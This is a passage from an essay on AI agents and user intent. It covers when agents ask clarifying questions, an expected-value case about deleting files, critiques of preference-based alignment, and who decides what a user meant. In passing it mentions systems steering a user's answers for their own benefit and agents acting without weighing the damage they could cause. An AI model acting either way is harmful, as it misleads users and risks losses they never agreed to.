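When an agent learns the user's goal also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at set points during a task. Agents without a clear goal completed 40% of one set of tasks at least once in three attempts. Telling them the goal a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, close to the 80% with full instructions, but telling them after 70% of the work made no difference. In a separate test where agents could ask for missing information, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

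One reason may be that developers train language models mainly to answer questions, as *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) notes. Prompting alone doesn't solve the problem. In the experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models that were only prompted to ask either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that too many questions waste users' effort without improving the result.

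Li and colleagues instead reward a model for questions whose answers make the correct response more likely. This requires data that records which queries are ambiguous and what the correct response is. So even a system that learns to ask about intent depends on someone having labelled intent first.

### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment, so measuring them better would not be enough. A preference ranks one option above another but does not include the reason. If Maya keeps an old draft, she may be sentimental about it or need it as evidence in a dispute, and an agent that knows only her choice cannot tell what to do with the next draft. The paper also argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often in response to a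 particular situation, so a record of past choices may not apply to a new one.

Sometimes people have no ranking to report. Someone might have to choose between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their hesitation would count as a near tie. But adding a small sum of money to one option would settle a real tie, and it might not settle this choice.

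Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also call preferences socially constructed. Other people's values and norms can influence what someone wants, and in some cases they partly constitute it. A parent's wish for a child to do well, for example, consists partly of concern for the child's own good. Some social influences are oppressive, and satisfying the preferences they produce may not serve the person.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. The paper notes that this is closer to current practice than it sounds, since people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge them by criteria such as helpfulness, not by what they personally want. It also accepts that a reward model can be adequate for narrow tasks like buying groceries or planning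 a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another.

A standard of good assistance would still need some account of intent. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which tries to learn principles from people's reasons and values, lists showing an understanding of the user's intent as one principle.

Defenders of simpler models reply that a rough account of what the user wants is enough if the system remains uncertain and lets the user correct it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed a version of this idea in 2016, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that a good assistant does not assume it knows a person's preferences for certain.

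Suppose the agent is 90% sure that Maya doesn't need a certain file. Deleting an unneeded file is worth 5 units to her, losing a needed one is worth -100, and answering a question is worth -1.

Delete at once: 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5

Ask first: 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5

The agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the loss from asking, which here means whenever it is less than 99% sure. If it can instead move the file to a bin, from which Maya could restore it at a loss of 2, moving it without asking is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 4.3, which is better than asking. The agent doesn't need a theory of why Maya keeps files, because being able to undo a mistake makes up for much of what it doesn't know about her.

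This is a strong defence for tasks like Maya's, but it requires an agent that weighs the damage its mistakes could do. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested hardly did so, since they were almost as willing to act when the damage could spread as when it could not. Users also have to notice a mistake before they can correct it. A low-income student who has never heard of the Pell Grant will not complain that the chatbot left it out, and once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he will no longer object to them.

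### Who can say what a user meant

Intent has some of the same problems as race and gender. The six readings of Maya's request show that reasonable ways to operationalize intent can give different results, and adding answer C to the comparison reversed a ranking. The results would differ much less for a request to book a seat on the 9:15 train.

Intent is easier than sex to separate from related variables. Ji and colleagues could vary an instruction in 32 ways and keep the intended action fixed, because people can mean the same thing by different words. Intent is harder to separate when people work out what they want while answering a question, because the question then helps create the preference it was meant to measure. If the agent asks whether to delete drafts from before 2024, Maya may adopt a cut-off date she had never considered. This is usually harmless, and helping her decide may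 be useful. It becomes a problem when the system benefits from steering her answer, as it does with Bob.

Maya has the best claim to say what she meant, much as Dong and Wang give people the final say about their own gender. In both cases we can ask the person, but others may still act on a different interpretation. A recruiter may assume a nonbinary applicant is a woman, and an agent may interpret "clean up" as "delete". Annotators who label the intent behind a stranger's request are imputing it, like an auditor who guesses gender from a name.

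The right label again depends on the audit's purpose. An auditor should rely on Maya's own account to find out whether she got what she wanted. To judge whether the agent was careless, the auditor also needs to know how a sensible reader would have understood her words, just as an auditor of recruiters needs to know what gender the recruiters perceived.

However, there are more reasons to check what people say about their intent. Someone who asks a chatbot how to pick a lock may claim to be locked out of their own house, and believing a false claim could help a burglar. People also reinterpret their instructions afterwards. If Maya loses a file she needed, she may sincerely believe she never meant to include it. Keyes objects to outsiders assigning anyone a gender without consent, but courts routinely infer intent from conduct, and few people think they should stop.

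Maya's authority over what she meant also doesn't determine what the agent may do. Even if she truthfully says that she wanted her colleague's files gone, the agent should leave them where they are.
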